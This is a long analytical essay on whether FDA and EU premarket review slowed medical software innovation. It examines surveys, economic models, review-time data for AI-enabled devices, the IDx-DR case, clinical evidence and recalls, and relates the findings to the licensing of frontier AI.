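# Did Regulation Slow Innovation in Medical Software? The Evidence from the FDA and the EU, and What It Implies for Licensing Frontier AI

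## The claim and how it can be tested

Medical software helps doctors, patients and hospitals diagnose, monitor or treat disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of it under the medical device law, which Congress wrote in 1976 with physical products in mind. The European Union has its own device rules, and a stricter version has applied since May 2021. Both systems rely on premarket review, which means a regulator or certifier must check any product that poses more than minimal risk before the maker may sell it.

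Device makers and their investors have long argued that this review keeps useful products from patients. Opponents of licensing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now make a similar argument. Licensing proposals would require developers to get an authority's permission before building or releasing such a model, and opponents predict that this would harm innovation. Decades of medical device records can be used to check that kind of prediction.

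### Devices, classes and routes to market

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that looks for tumors in scans on an ordinary hospital computer. In *The Regulation of Medical AI* (2024), the economist Ariel Dora Stern contrasts this with the software inside a CT scanner, which the scanner needs in order to work. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices covers both kinds and had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

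American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Pathway to FDA Medical Device Approval*, Jeffrey Shuren's 2011 testimony to Congress as head of the FDA's device center, gives examples of each. Adhesive bandages are in Class I, where makers mostly just register and follow general rules on manufacturing and labeling. Class II holds moderate-risk products such as intravenous catheters and powered wheelchairs, and Class III holds heart valves and coronary stents. SaMD typically falls in Class II, though Stern notes that the FDA often chooses not to enforce its requirements on low-risk software.

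Most reviewed devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may ask for clinical data, but it still judges the device by comparison with the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request and must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Later products can use that device as their predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, applies to Class III devices and normally relies on clinical trials.

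In Europe, device makers certify products in the lowest class themselves. For higher classes, they hire a notified body, a private organization that a member state has designated to check devices, rather than applying to a central agency. The notified body's certificate lets the maker apply the CE mark and sell across the EU.

### The 2010 survey

The best-known numbers behind the industry claim come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010). Makower is a device inventor and venture investor who taught at Stanford, and a device manufacturers' trade association and a venture capital trade association supported the work. The 204 companies that answered the survey were mostly small and early-stage, with a median of 33 employees. On average, they estimated that taking a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost $31 million, including $24 million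 for stages that depended on or related to the FDA. For a PMA device, the figures were $94 million and $75 million. Respondents also said their devices reached American patients two years later than European patients.

Makower made this argument to a House subcommittee in February 2011: "Investment is drying up, companies are moving overseas or closing their doors" (Medical Xpress, 2011). *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl*, a later article from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, gives the $24 million figure as the average cost of dealing with the FDA's requirements but does not mention whose average it is.

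Makower and colleagues asked companies how many months each stage of development took and how much they spent per month during it, then multiplied the two. Their $24 million figure is roughly everything a firm spent during the stages they marked as FDA-related, which include the clinical studies. Testing the industry claim requires the difference between that spending and what the same firm would have spent with no FDA, which the survey did not measure. Some firms would have run trials anyway to persuade surgeons and insurers.

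ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, estimated that developing a complex therapeutic device costs $53.9 million, including $20 million for non-clinical work and $32.1 million for clinical work. That leaves under $2 million for the FDA review itself. If review is expensive, it is mainly because of the evidence it requires firms to collect.

The sample is also unusual. Makower and colleagues recruited through the trade and venture associations, and about 20 percent of the companies they targeted responded. PMA firms made up 32 percent of respondents, although they counted only 15 original PMA approvals by the FDA in 2009, against about 3,000 510(k) clearances. They conceded that the size of the costs suggested a self-selected group of firms whose products needed clinical data. The largest groups of respondents worked in orthopedics, cardiology and surgery, so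 $24 million is a poor guide to what a software firm with a 510(k) would spend.

The comparison with Europe also has problems. Respondents reported that it took 31 months to get from first contact with the FDA to 510(k) clearance, against 7 months in Europe, but the 31-month figure comes from 15 companies. Measured from first filing, the American process took 10 months. In FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), an FDA spokesman called the comparison "apples to oranges" because companies come to the FDA earlier in development than they come to European certifiers.

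The survey is still decent evidence of what venture-backed device firms experienced and believed in 2010. About 44 percent reported that key FDA staff changed partway through their review, and 22 percent rated the agency mostly or highly predictable, compared with 85 percent for the European authorities. Shuren agreed that the FDA's lack of clarity and consistency added to development costs. He also said that more than half of 510(k) submissions had quality problems, so applicants caused some of the delay.

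### Four effects that the claim runs together

"Regulation slows innovation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often quoted as evidence for another.

Delay is the easiest to measure. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first high-risk device of its type spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it. By her rough calculation, a delay of that length costs a firm the equivalent of at least 7 percent of its total spending to bring such a device to market.

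Added cost is whatever a firm spends on testing, paperwork and specialist staff because a regulator requires it.

Deterrence means that nobody starts a product, or that a firm abandons it before filing, so it leaves almost no trace. The closest evidence is indirect. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on Stern's paper, noted that smaller private firms made 14 percent of follow-on devices but only 7 percent of truly new ones. Deterrence could explain this difference, but so could large firms being better at inventing new devices.

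Diversion covers products that are made but go to another market. A company may launch abroad first. Today's Medical Developments (2011) reported a survey in which 76 percent of respondents' companies had done so with some device in the previous three years, although only 14 percent gave quicker and easier foreign rules as the reason and 22 percent cited the cost of American trials. A software developer can also drop the medical claim and sell the same kind of product as a wellness tool. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (Svempe, 2024), a literature review, describes both kinds of diversion in Europe. Small firms there may position products as health and wellness devices, and some manufacturers have left the EU for markets such as the United States, the opposite of the move Makower's respondents described.

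These effects need different remedies. Faster reviews would shorten delay but do little about the price of a clinical trial. Diverting software into wellness products may not reduce patients' access at all, but the people who would check whether it works no longer see it.

### Two theories of what review does

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) made the classic economic case against premarket review by studying drugs. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug works, on top of the existing proof of safety, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. The average number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

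To separate the law's effect from other causes, Peltzman fitted a simple model to data from the years before the change, predicting the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on physicians and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after the change, the model forecast about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then weighed the benefits patients lost on effective drugs against the money they saved on useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

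The weak point in Peltzman's argument is its forecast. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so his result depends on whether a model with 15 yearly observations correctly forecast a recovery. His comparison with Britain supports the result, since the ratio of American to British introductions fell from 1.13 in 1960–61 to 0.52 in 1966–71.

The opposing theory is that review creates demand. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) model this formally in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*. In the preprint, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), a firm has a product of uncertain quality, though it can guess the quality better than the regulator can. The firm can run costly experiments with public results, submit the product, or withdraw it. The regulator can veto the product and wants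 higher quality than the firm would settle for. Since an untested product will not pass, the firm runs more experiments than it would if it could sell without approval.

When review makes buyers less uncertain about quality, they try new products more readily and leave inferior ones sooner, even if review has not raised average quality. In the model, a buyer may switch to a reviewed product faster than to an unreviewed one that initially looks slightly better. Shuren made the same point when he told Congress that FDA review gives manufacturers "a worldwide base of consumer confidence."

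This matters most for unknown firms. A hospital that cannot judge a start-up's software can still rely on the FDA's judgment of it, whereas a large company already has a reputation. The model has only one firm at the review stage, so it does not include competition between unknown and well-known firms. The paper comes closest when it cites Law and Marks, who found that occupational licensing can help minority workers where employers would otherwise guess at their ability. The paper also leaves out some costs of review, and the effect depends on buyers trusting the regulator.

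The two theories are partly compatible. Peltzman counted new products, while Carpenter and colleagues predicted how much people use good ones, and a market could have fewer products and more use. Peltzman described the rival mechanism in a footnote, saying that if independent certification were worth more to buyers than it cost drug firms, the 1962 law would have raised the output of new drugs. He concluded from the data that it had not. The theories do disagree about clinical trials, which Makower's survey counts as a cost and Carpenter and colleagues treat as the main thing review produces.

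### A condition for entry

A simple inequality puts both theories in one place. A firm goes ahead with a product if

$$p \cdot V \cdot e^{-rT} > D + C$$

Here *p* is the chance of authorization, *V* the value of the market once the product is on sale, *r* the yearly discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth to the firm for each year it waits), *T* the delay in years, *D* the development cost, and *C* the cost of complying with review. The formula is crude because it assumes that the firm commits all its money at the start, while real firms can stop halfway.

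The numbers below are invented. Two products each cost $12 million to develop, and the discount rate for both is 10 percent. Review takes two years, costs $3 million and ends in authorization 80 percent of the time.

| Invented product | Review? | *V* ($m) | Expected value today ($m) | Total cost ($m) | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound-tracking tool, well-known company | No | 20 | 20.0 | 12 | Yes |
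| Wound-tracking tool, well-known company | Yes | 20 | 13.1 | 15 | No |
| Scan reader, unknown start-up | No | 10 | 10.0 | 12 | No |
| Scan reader, unknown start-up | Yes | 25 | 16.4 | 15 | Yes |

The delay, the risk of refusal and the compliance cost of review together stop the wound-tracking tool from launching. If any one of them were removed, the tool would launch despite the other two. A manager who blamed the FDA for the decision would be right, but could not single out one reform as the one that was needed.

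Review has the opposite effect on the scan reader. Without it, hospitals distrust the start-up and the market is worth only $10 million. Authorization raises that to $25 million, which more than covers the burden of review. With these numbers, any reviewed product needs a market of about $22.9 million to break even, so the wound-tracking tool would launch too if authorization raised its value by 15 percent. Much of the dispute is about how far *V* depends on authorization, which the 2010 survey did not measure.

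At a discount rate of 25 percent, which is plausible for a start-up funded by venture capital, the scan reader's expected value drops to $12.1 million and it fails as well. Waiting therefore does the most harm to the same small firms that have the most to gain from the trust that regulatory approval brings.

The same inequality covers diversion, because a firm can calculate it for Germany, or for a wellness version with no review and a smaller market, and choose the option with the best result. The inequality does not measure whether a launch is good for patients, since a product that review stops may not have worked.

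### Why counting devices is not enough

The FDA's list of about 1,450 AI-enabled devices shows only the products that were authorized, so it does not settle the industry claim, though people use it that way. Makower and colleagues could not work out how the success rate had changed over time because the FDA did not publish total submissions. Even with that number, nobody has a count of the products that firms never submitted, and the second row of the table would not appear in any record. The Mercatus article makes the critics' point that we will never know which technologies stayed on scratch pads, but for the same reason nobody can assume there were many. The list also omits low-risk software that reaches users without authorization.

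It is also easy to choose totals that support one side. Makower and colleagues pointed to a $1 billion fall in yearly venture investment in devices since 2008, though they acknowledged the financial crisis. A few months later, Shuren told Congress that devices had risen from 13th to 4th among American sectors for venture capital over ten years. Both claims can be correct, but neither separates the effect of a rule from other causes.

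The evidence on this question falls into roughly four grades. Opinion surveys are the weakest because they record what interested parties believe would have happened without the rule. Counts and timelines are better because they come from records, and they can measure delay well but not deterrence.

Comparing countries can help show what would have happened without a rule, provided that the countries differ mainly in that rule, but they rarely do. The trade outlet DOTmed, covering testimony by Makower and others, quoted the objection that EU law at the time did not require makers to show that a device was effective, so American and European reviewers were not doing the same job. One country's rule can also affect innovation in another. Peltzman noted that most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales, so the American law probably discouraged some of them too, making Britain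 an imperfect control.

Natural experiments are the strongest evidence available here. A regulator changes the rule for some products and leaves similar ones alone, and researchers compare how the two groups change over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. The untouched group stands in for what would have happened without the change, which a survey would ask people to imagine. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) applied this method to device types that the FDA moved to a lower class, and found more patenting and more new firms afterwards. Regulators usually relax rules on products they already understand, so the results apply most directly to established types of device and much less to the first of a kind.

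## How long the FDA takes to clear AI-enabled devices

For each device it authorizes, the FDA publishes the date it received the submission and the date it decided, so we can measure how long each review took. AI-enabled devices are a good test case because the FDA went from authorizing one or two of them a year to several hundred. If review becomes a bottleneck when a technology grows quickly, reviews of these devices should have become much longer.

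### Growth since 1995

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) covers all 1,430 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025. There were 42 in the 21 years to 2015, 190 from 2016 to 2019, 406 from 2020 to 2022 and 792 from 2023 to 2025, including a record 331 in 2025. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, none of which uses generative AI, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The latest decision on the list dates from June 29, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, so 1,614 is a mid-2026 total.

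Published counts often disagree, partly because the FDA sometimes adds older devices to its list, as the trade news site MedTech Dive (2026) explains. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the November 2024 version of the list and found 33 devices for 1995–2015, where Lee and Youn later found 42. For 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counts 168 devices, Mesko's article counts 235, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 253. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) gives a lower figure for 2025, 295. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, used AI to identify the devices, and its monthly figures stop in November.

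The FDA builds its list of AI-enabled devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorized devices. The list may therefore miss devices whose makers never mention machine learning, and some of its growth could come from makers starting to use the term. Stern's keyword search of FDA summaries has the same weakness. It found the same rise, from a few clearances a year through 2016 to 91 in the first three quarters of 2021. Still, a change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain an increase as large as the one in Mesko's yearly counts, from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

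Lee and Youn also count authorizations rather than products, so they count software again if the company gets a new clearance for an updated version.

Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 (96.2 percent) came through the 510(k) pathway, 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. Three-quarters went through the FDA's radiology panel. Radiology's share rose from 36 percent in 1995–2015 to 86 percent in 2020–2022, then fell to 78 percent in 2023–2025. Lee and Youn suggest that radiology leads because hospitals digitized scans early and in a common format, tasks such as spotting a lesion are well defined, and scanner makers could add AI to machines they already sold. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a news report on another study of the same 1,430 devices, lists nine for pathology and none for psychiatry.

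Lee and Youn attribute 65 percent of authorizations to start-ups and 27 percent to large established companies, although they classified most of the smaller firms only by founding year and name. Radiology accounted for 72 percent of the start-ups' devices and 93 percent of the large companies' devices.

### What the review clock measures

Researchers usually measure review time as the number of calendar days from when the FDA receives a submission to when it decides, including the weeks it spends waiting for the firm to answer its questions. The agency also counts "FDA days," which include only the days when the submission is under review at the agency. The difference is large. *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft agreement between the FDA and industry, sets a goal of deciding 90 percent of ordinary PMA applications within 180 FDA days, while the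 goal for the average total time is 285 calendar days.

Neither count includes the time before filing, when firms collect data and run any clinical studies. A firm can also ask for the FDA's advice in a pre-submission. Under the draft agreement, the agency would have 70 days to reply in most cases, plus 45 days for a new kind of short follow-up. A firm that used both could wait 115 days for answers before filing, although its engineers could keep working in the meantime. In Makower's survey, about two-thirds of the time from first contact with the FDA to clearance came before filing.

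The published averages probably understate how long a typical applicant spends in review. FDA's list of AI-enabled devices omits failed submissions, and its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 excludes files that closed without a decision, such as withdrawals. A start-up that answered questions for a year and then gave up would not lengthen any of these averages.

Rapid growth in submissions adds a smaller distortion in the same direction. Most studies group devices by the year of the decision, and when submissions are rising, the slower reviews from the latest and largest batch are still pending and go uncounted.

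### Review times by route

Peer-reviewed studies give review times up to 2024. Figures for later periods come from Innolitics, which analyzed one quarter separately in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The table gives the median number of days from receipt to decision, except for the two De Novo devices of 2026, whose times it lists individually.

| Period of authorization | Devices | 510(k) | De Novo | Source |
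|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2024 | 952 | 134 | 264 | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
| 2024 | 168 | 151 | 372 | Almarie and colleagues |
| January–November 2025 | 295 | 142 | not given | Innolitics |
| April–June 2026 | 86 | 170.5 (Traditional), 29 (Special) | 328 and 485 | Innolitics |

Innolitics's median 510(k) clearance time rises from 142 days in 2025 to 170.5 in 2026, but most of the increase may come from a change in what Innolitics counted. The 2025 median covers all 510(k) clearances, while the 2026 median covers only Traditional ones, which go through the full-length review. It leaves out Special 510(k)s, a shorter review for certain changes to a maker's own cleared device. In the second quarter of 2026, Aidoc used a Special 510(k) to move a program that flags urgent head scans to a cloud system, and Imeka used one to extend its brain MRI software to adolescents. Specials made up 12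 of the 84 clearances that quarter. If the other 72 were all Traditional and took longer than the Specials, the median for all 84 would be at about the 42nd percentile of the Traditional times, somewhat below 170.5 days. Innolitics does not give the combined figure.

Almarie and colleagues wrote that devices authorized in 2024 had shorter review times than those authorized from 1995 to 2023. The figures from Zapotoczny and colleagues contradict this. Their 134-day median for 510(k) devices includes most of 2024, so the median for earlier years was probably no higher, and the 151 days for 2024 would be an increase. Almarie and colleagues also included only 168 devices from 2024, while later counts range from 235 to 253, and nobody has checked whether the missing devices were reviewed faster or slower.

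De Novo review takes much longer. The 2024 median was 372 days, based on nine devices. Of the two devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, DeepView, which identifies burned skin that is unlikely to heal on its own, took about 11 months, and neuropacs, which analyzes MRI scans to help neurologists tell Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders, took about 16. As part of a De Novo decision, the FDA also writes the requirements for the new device type, such as the accuracy tests a maker must run, so the first applicant waits while the FDA writes requirements that competitors will also use.

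The two 2024 medians differ by 221 days. The inequality from the previous section implies that a wait that much longer reduces the present value of a product's sales by about 14 percent at a discount rate of 25 percent a year, and by about 6 percent at a rate of 10 percent. Small firms bear most of this cost. In fiscal year 2025, 81 percent of firms that filed a De Novo request for any kind of device qualified as small businesses, compared with 51 percent of 510(k) filers, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

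Review times also vary widely within a route. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 510(k) reviews ranging from 7 to 722 days. In 2025, by Innolitics' count, 24 percent of clearances took under 90 days and 22 percent took over 200. A start-up cannot plan around the median, because it needs enough money to last through a review of more than 200 days.

Some of this variation depends on the medical field. Zapotoczny and colleagues report a median of 127 days for radiology, 245 for hematology, 260 for pathology and 275 for anesthesiology, although the last three fields had only 8 to 18 devices each. Because three-quarters of the devices are in radiology, the overall median mostly reflects that field. It will tend to rise as AI spreads to other fields, even if reviewers work no more slowly, and it understates the wait for start-ups entering those fields.

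### Devices for children

Zapotoczny and colleagues found 42 devices with labels that specifically included patients under 18. The FDA took a median of 162 days to review them, compared with 134 days for 906 other devices that went through the 510(k) or De Novo pathway. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Reviewers may ask for more evidence when a device is for children. Six of the 42 pediatric devices (14 percent) listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But devices with labels that specified adult ages took 158 days, almost as long as the pediatric ones, while devices with labels that gave no age took 134. Longer reviews may be associated with stating any age, perhaps because makers do so for more complex products. The mix of specialties probably matters too, and Zapotoczny and colleagues did not adjust for it. Neurology devices,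 which take longer to review than radiology devices, made up 31 percent of the pediatric devices but under 4 percent of the whole list.

Only five distinct AI-enabled devices were exclusively for children, and the first reached the market in 2020. Zapotoczny and colleagues point to a shortage of pediatric data for training and testing, along with the financial and ethical barriers that hold back all children's devices. These problems arise long before a firm files anything, so the 28 extra days cannot explain why these products are so rare.

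### The FDA's time goals and the slowdown of 2026

Under the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA), device makers pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to time goals. Congress renews the program every five years, and the current version runs through fiscal year 2027. Most review goals are in FDA days, which count only the time a submission is with the agency. The FDA and industry share responsibility for the goals for average total time, which also includes the firm's days.

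The FDA says that it met or was on track to meet 46 of its 48 goals for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. According to the report to Congress, it had met 30 and missed two, and 16 were still open. Both misses were on the total time that firms experience, for PMA applications in 2023 and for 510(k) submissions in 2024. The FDA has kept its commitments on the days it spends on review.

This split helps to interpret the long De Novo reviews. The current goal is to decide 70 percent of them within 150 FDA days, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. The FDA did not report missing that goal for 2023, when many of the devices authorized in 2024 would have entered review. If the nine AI-enabled De Novos followed the general pattern, firms spent more than half of the median 372 days working on answers. The data do not show whose fault that was. A firm may have sent a weak file, as Shuren said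 more than half of 510(k) applicants did, or a reviewer may have asked for a study that nobody had mentioned earlier.

The total-time goal for 510(k)s fell from an average of 128 days for fiscal year 2023 to 112 by 2025. AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 took well over that, averaging 150 days by Innolitics' figures, but they do not seem to have been slower than other devices. MedTech Dive (2026), citing an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported that all 510(k)s averaged about 156 days in the first half of 2026, up seven or eight from a year earlier. That puts the average for the first half of 2025 at around 148 days.

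Other routes slowed as well. The average PMA approval took 599 days in the first half of 2026, against 402 the year before, and De Novo reviews took about 8 percent longer. BTIG attributed the PMA increase to a few outliers, which is plausible with only 23 approvals. Clearing old applications also raises the average, because an application's review time counts only once the FDA decides it. That may have happened here, since the FDA approved 10 more PMA devices than in the first half of 2025.

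The slowdown followed the loss of more than 3,000 FDA jobs in 2025, and MedTech Dive has reported heavy workloads and departures at the device center. Staff cuts are a likely cause, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other factors. The growth of AI looks like a weaker explanation, because Innolitics counted about 167 AI authorizations in the first half of 2026, about the same number as in the first half of 2025. That evidence is ambiguous, though, since slower reviews would also reduce the number of decisions.

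The next user-fee agreement would not speed up clearance much. The draft sets the 510(k) goal at 128 days for fiscal year 2028 and lowers it by four days a year, returning it to 112 only in 2032. FDA officials said they were aiming for consistent reviews rather than shorter timelines, according to *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

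### IDx-DR from founding to payment

Formal review is one stage in a much longer process, as the history of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, shows. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorized to give this kind of screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care office take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

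Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded the company, IDx, in 2010. The main study behind its FDA application enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites in 2017. Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that the software correctly identified 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild disease and 90.7 percent of those without it. The targets they had set in advance were 85 and 82.5 percent. The company filed a De Novo request in January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later.

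| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Founding to first trial participant | 2010 to January 2017 | about 7 years |
| Trial enrollment | January to July 2017 | about 6 months |
| Analysis and preparation of the filing | July 2017 to January 2018 | about 6 months |
| FDA review | January 12 to April 11, 2018 | 89 days |
| Authorization to a dedicated billing code | April 2018 to January 2021 | about 33 months |

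Review took about 3 percent of the time from founding to authorization, and about 2 percent of the time from founding to January 2021, when American doctors got a billing code for this kind of autonomous eye test. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, left the price to its regional contractors for the first year and set a national rate in 2022.

The 3 percent figure is too low as a measure of how much regulation delayed IDx, for two reasons. First, the FDA had given the device breakthrough status, which brings closer attention from reviewers. With the median De Novo review time of 2024, the share would have been 11 or 12 percent. Second, IDx ran the trial largely because the FDA would expect one. The period from the first participant to the FDA's decision was 15 months, or about 15 percent of the time to authorization. Part of the earlier seven years also went into satisfying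 the agency, but the public dates do not show how much. Insurers and doctors might have demanded a trial anyway, so some of the 15 months might have been needed even without the FDA.

The 33-month wait for a billing code after authorization was a bigger commercial problem for IDx than the review. If the company had earned nothing until the code existed, the wait would have cut the present value of its sales roughly in half at a 25 percent discount rate, while the review would have cut it by 6 percent. IDx did make some early sales, so the actual loss was smaller. A founder who remembers the whole period as "getting approved" might blame the FDA for a delay that came mostly from development and payment. One successful company is weak evidence, and a firm that ran out of money in year six would have left no timeline to examine.

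### Whether review has become a bottleneck

The FDA authorized about 135 AI-enabled devices a year from 2020 to 2022 and 331 in 2025, with at most a modest increase in review time. The median 510(k) review took 151 days in 2024 and 142 in 2025, compared with a long-run median of 134. If the agency had been able to handle only 135 files a year while 331 arrived, its backlog would have grown by 196 files in a year, and a firm that filed at the end of that year would have waited nearly a year and a half longer than one that filed at the start.

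This is good evidence against the strongest version of the industry claim, that the FDA could not keep up with AI. Foreign companies also kept applying. In 2024, 58 percent of the AI-enabled devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had foreign sponsors, from 23 countries, and reviews of their devices took no longer than reviews of American firms' devices. These sponsors would not have applied if they had thought the American process hopeless.

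The size of the FDA's existing system helped it handle the growth in AI-enabled devices, however. The agency cleared 1,669 devices in total through the 510(k) route in the first half of 2026, and only about a tenth were AI-enabled. Total clearances were growing by about 2.5 percent a year. The growth in AI was large for the AI industry but a small part of the agency's workload, and most of it was in radiology, where reviewers already had many similar products to compare.

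Review times also cannot show whether the 510(k) route shapes what firms build. A maker with a new idea can file a De Novo request and wait about a year, or describe the product so that it resembles one already on the market, file a 510(k), and wait about five months. Almarie and colleagues think the difference in time and evidence required probably encouraged firms to choose the 510(k). Of the 141 predicates cited for the 2024 devices, 50 were not AI products. Some of those matches are natural, since a CT scanner with a new AI feature is much like the previous scanner, but others may be stretched. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market advertised abilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared, as one would expect if firms obtained a narrow clearance and then sold a broader product.

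In Stern's data, by contrast, 1.7 percent of AI devices used De Novo between 2010 and 2022, compared with 0.4 percent of all the devices she studied, so AI makers were more willing than others to take the slow route. But that 1.7 percent is only five devices, and neither set of figures includes firms that expected a year-long review and built something else.

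## What happened after clearance: clinical evidence, recalls and use

People who argue that review keeps beneficial technology from patients assume that the technology is beneficial. Nobody can examine the products that firms never filed, but anyone can look up the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized. If makers had proved that most of these devices helped patients, and hospitals had bought them quickly, a product lost to review would probably have benefited patients too. That is harder to assume if the authorized devices had little evidence behind them and few users.

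### What makers had shown at clearance

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices on its list at the end of August 2024. It found a clinical performance study, meaning a test of how accurately the device diagnoses or predicts in patients or on their records, for 505 devices (56 percent). The makers of 218 others (24 percent) stated that they had done no such study, and the makers of the remaining 180 did not say whether they had.

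About half of the 505 studies came with no description of their design. In 193, the makers ran the device on records that hospitals already had. Another 41 followed new patients without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized trials. So only 53 of the 903 devices, about 6 percent, had a study that the maker described as prospective. Makers reported the device's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, for 183 of the 505.

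These figures understate what the FDA saw, because the full 510(k) file can contain test data that the short public summary leaves out. The figures are a better guide to what a hospital could learn before buying. Summaries for newer devices disclose only a little more. Almarie and colleagues found that, among devices authorized in 2024, 29 percent of summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients a device correctly clears), and 15.5 percent reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients. An earlier review had found race or ethnicity reported for 3.6 percent of devices authorized through 2023.

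Greater accuracy also may not help patients. A program can find more lesions without anyone living longer, for instance if the extra lesions are harmless. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials that measured what happened to patients. For every device authorized up to early December 2025, they followed the links from FDA summary pages to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a linked trial. The main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 cases, and something like workflow speed in three. The last three trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The paper counts these three whether or not patients did better.

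The count of three is probably too low, because a trial that a company starts after clearance will not normally appear in a summary written for clearance. Windecker and colleagues also found, on a shorter list, 53 devices with prospective studies, so the registry links miss some studies. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2 percent of devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found six with data from randomized trials and three with patient outcomes. This is only partly independent confirmation, because all these researchers worked from the same FDA list and mostly the same documents.

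The gap matters more for some devices than for others. Some radiology software sharpens an image or outlines an organ that a technician would otherwise trace by hand, and a mortality trial of such a tool would be a waste of money. The IDx-DR trial would also count as measuring a stand-in, since it tested whether the software detected eye disease and not whether patients kept their sight. Doctors already know that treating diabetic retinopathy early saves sight, so testing accuracy was reasonable. The missing trials are more worrying for software meant to change treatment in ways nobody has studied.

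Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Investors value a start-up more for its FDA clearance than for proof that patients benefit, and the 510(k) route requires only equivalence to a predicate, which may itself have had little testing. They also say that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, but the Medicare data discussed below do not fit that claim well.

### What recalls can and cannot show

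Recalls are the obvious place to check whether light review let bad products through. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 devices (6.3 percent) to 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a device with several recall numbers accounts for several events.

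Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the share in an earlier study of 510(k) devices in general. A given device's risk of recall in its first year was much lower. Lee and colleagues estimated it at 3.4 percent, rising to 8.2 percent within five years.

The 43 percent figure is also inflated because many devices on the list had been on sale for only a year or two, so any recall had to come early. The 3.4 and 8.2 percent estimates allow for this and still show early clustering, with about two-fifths of the five-year risk falling in the first year, compared with one-fifth if the risk were spread evenly. The comparison with other 510(k) devices is less reliable because the earlier study covered products from 2008 to 2017, which had more time to accumulate late recalls.

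Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This matters for how much evidence a regulator should ask for, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. They found recalls for 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8 percent of those whose makers said they had done none.

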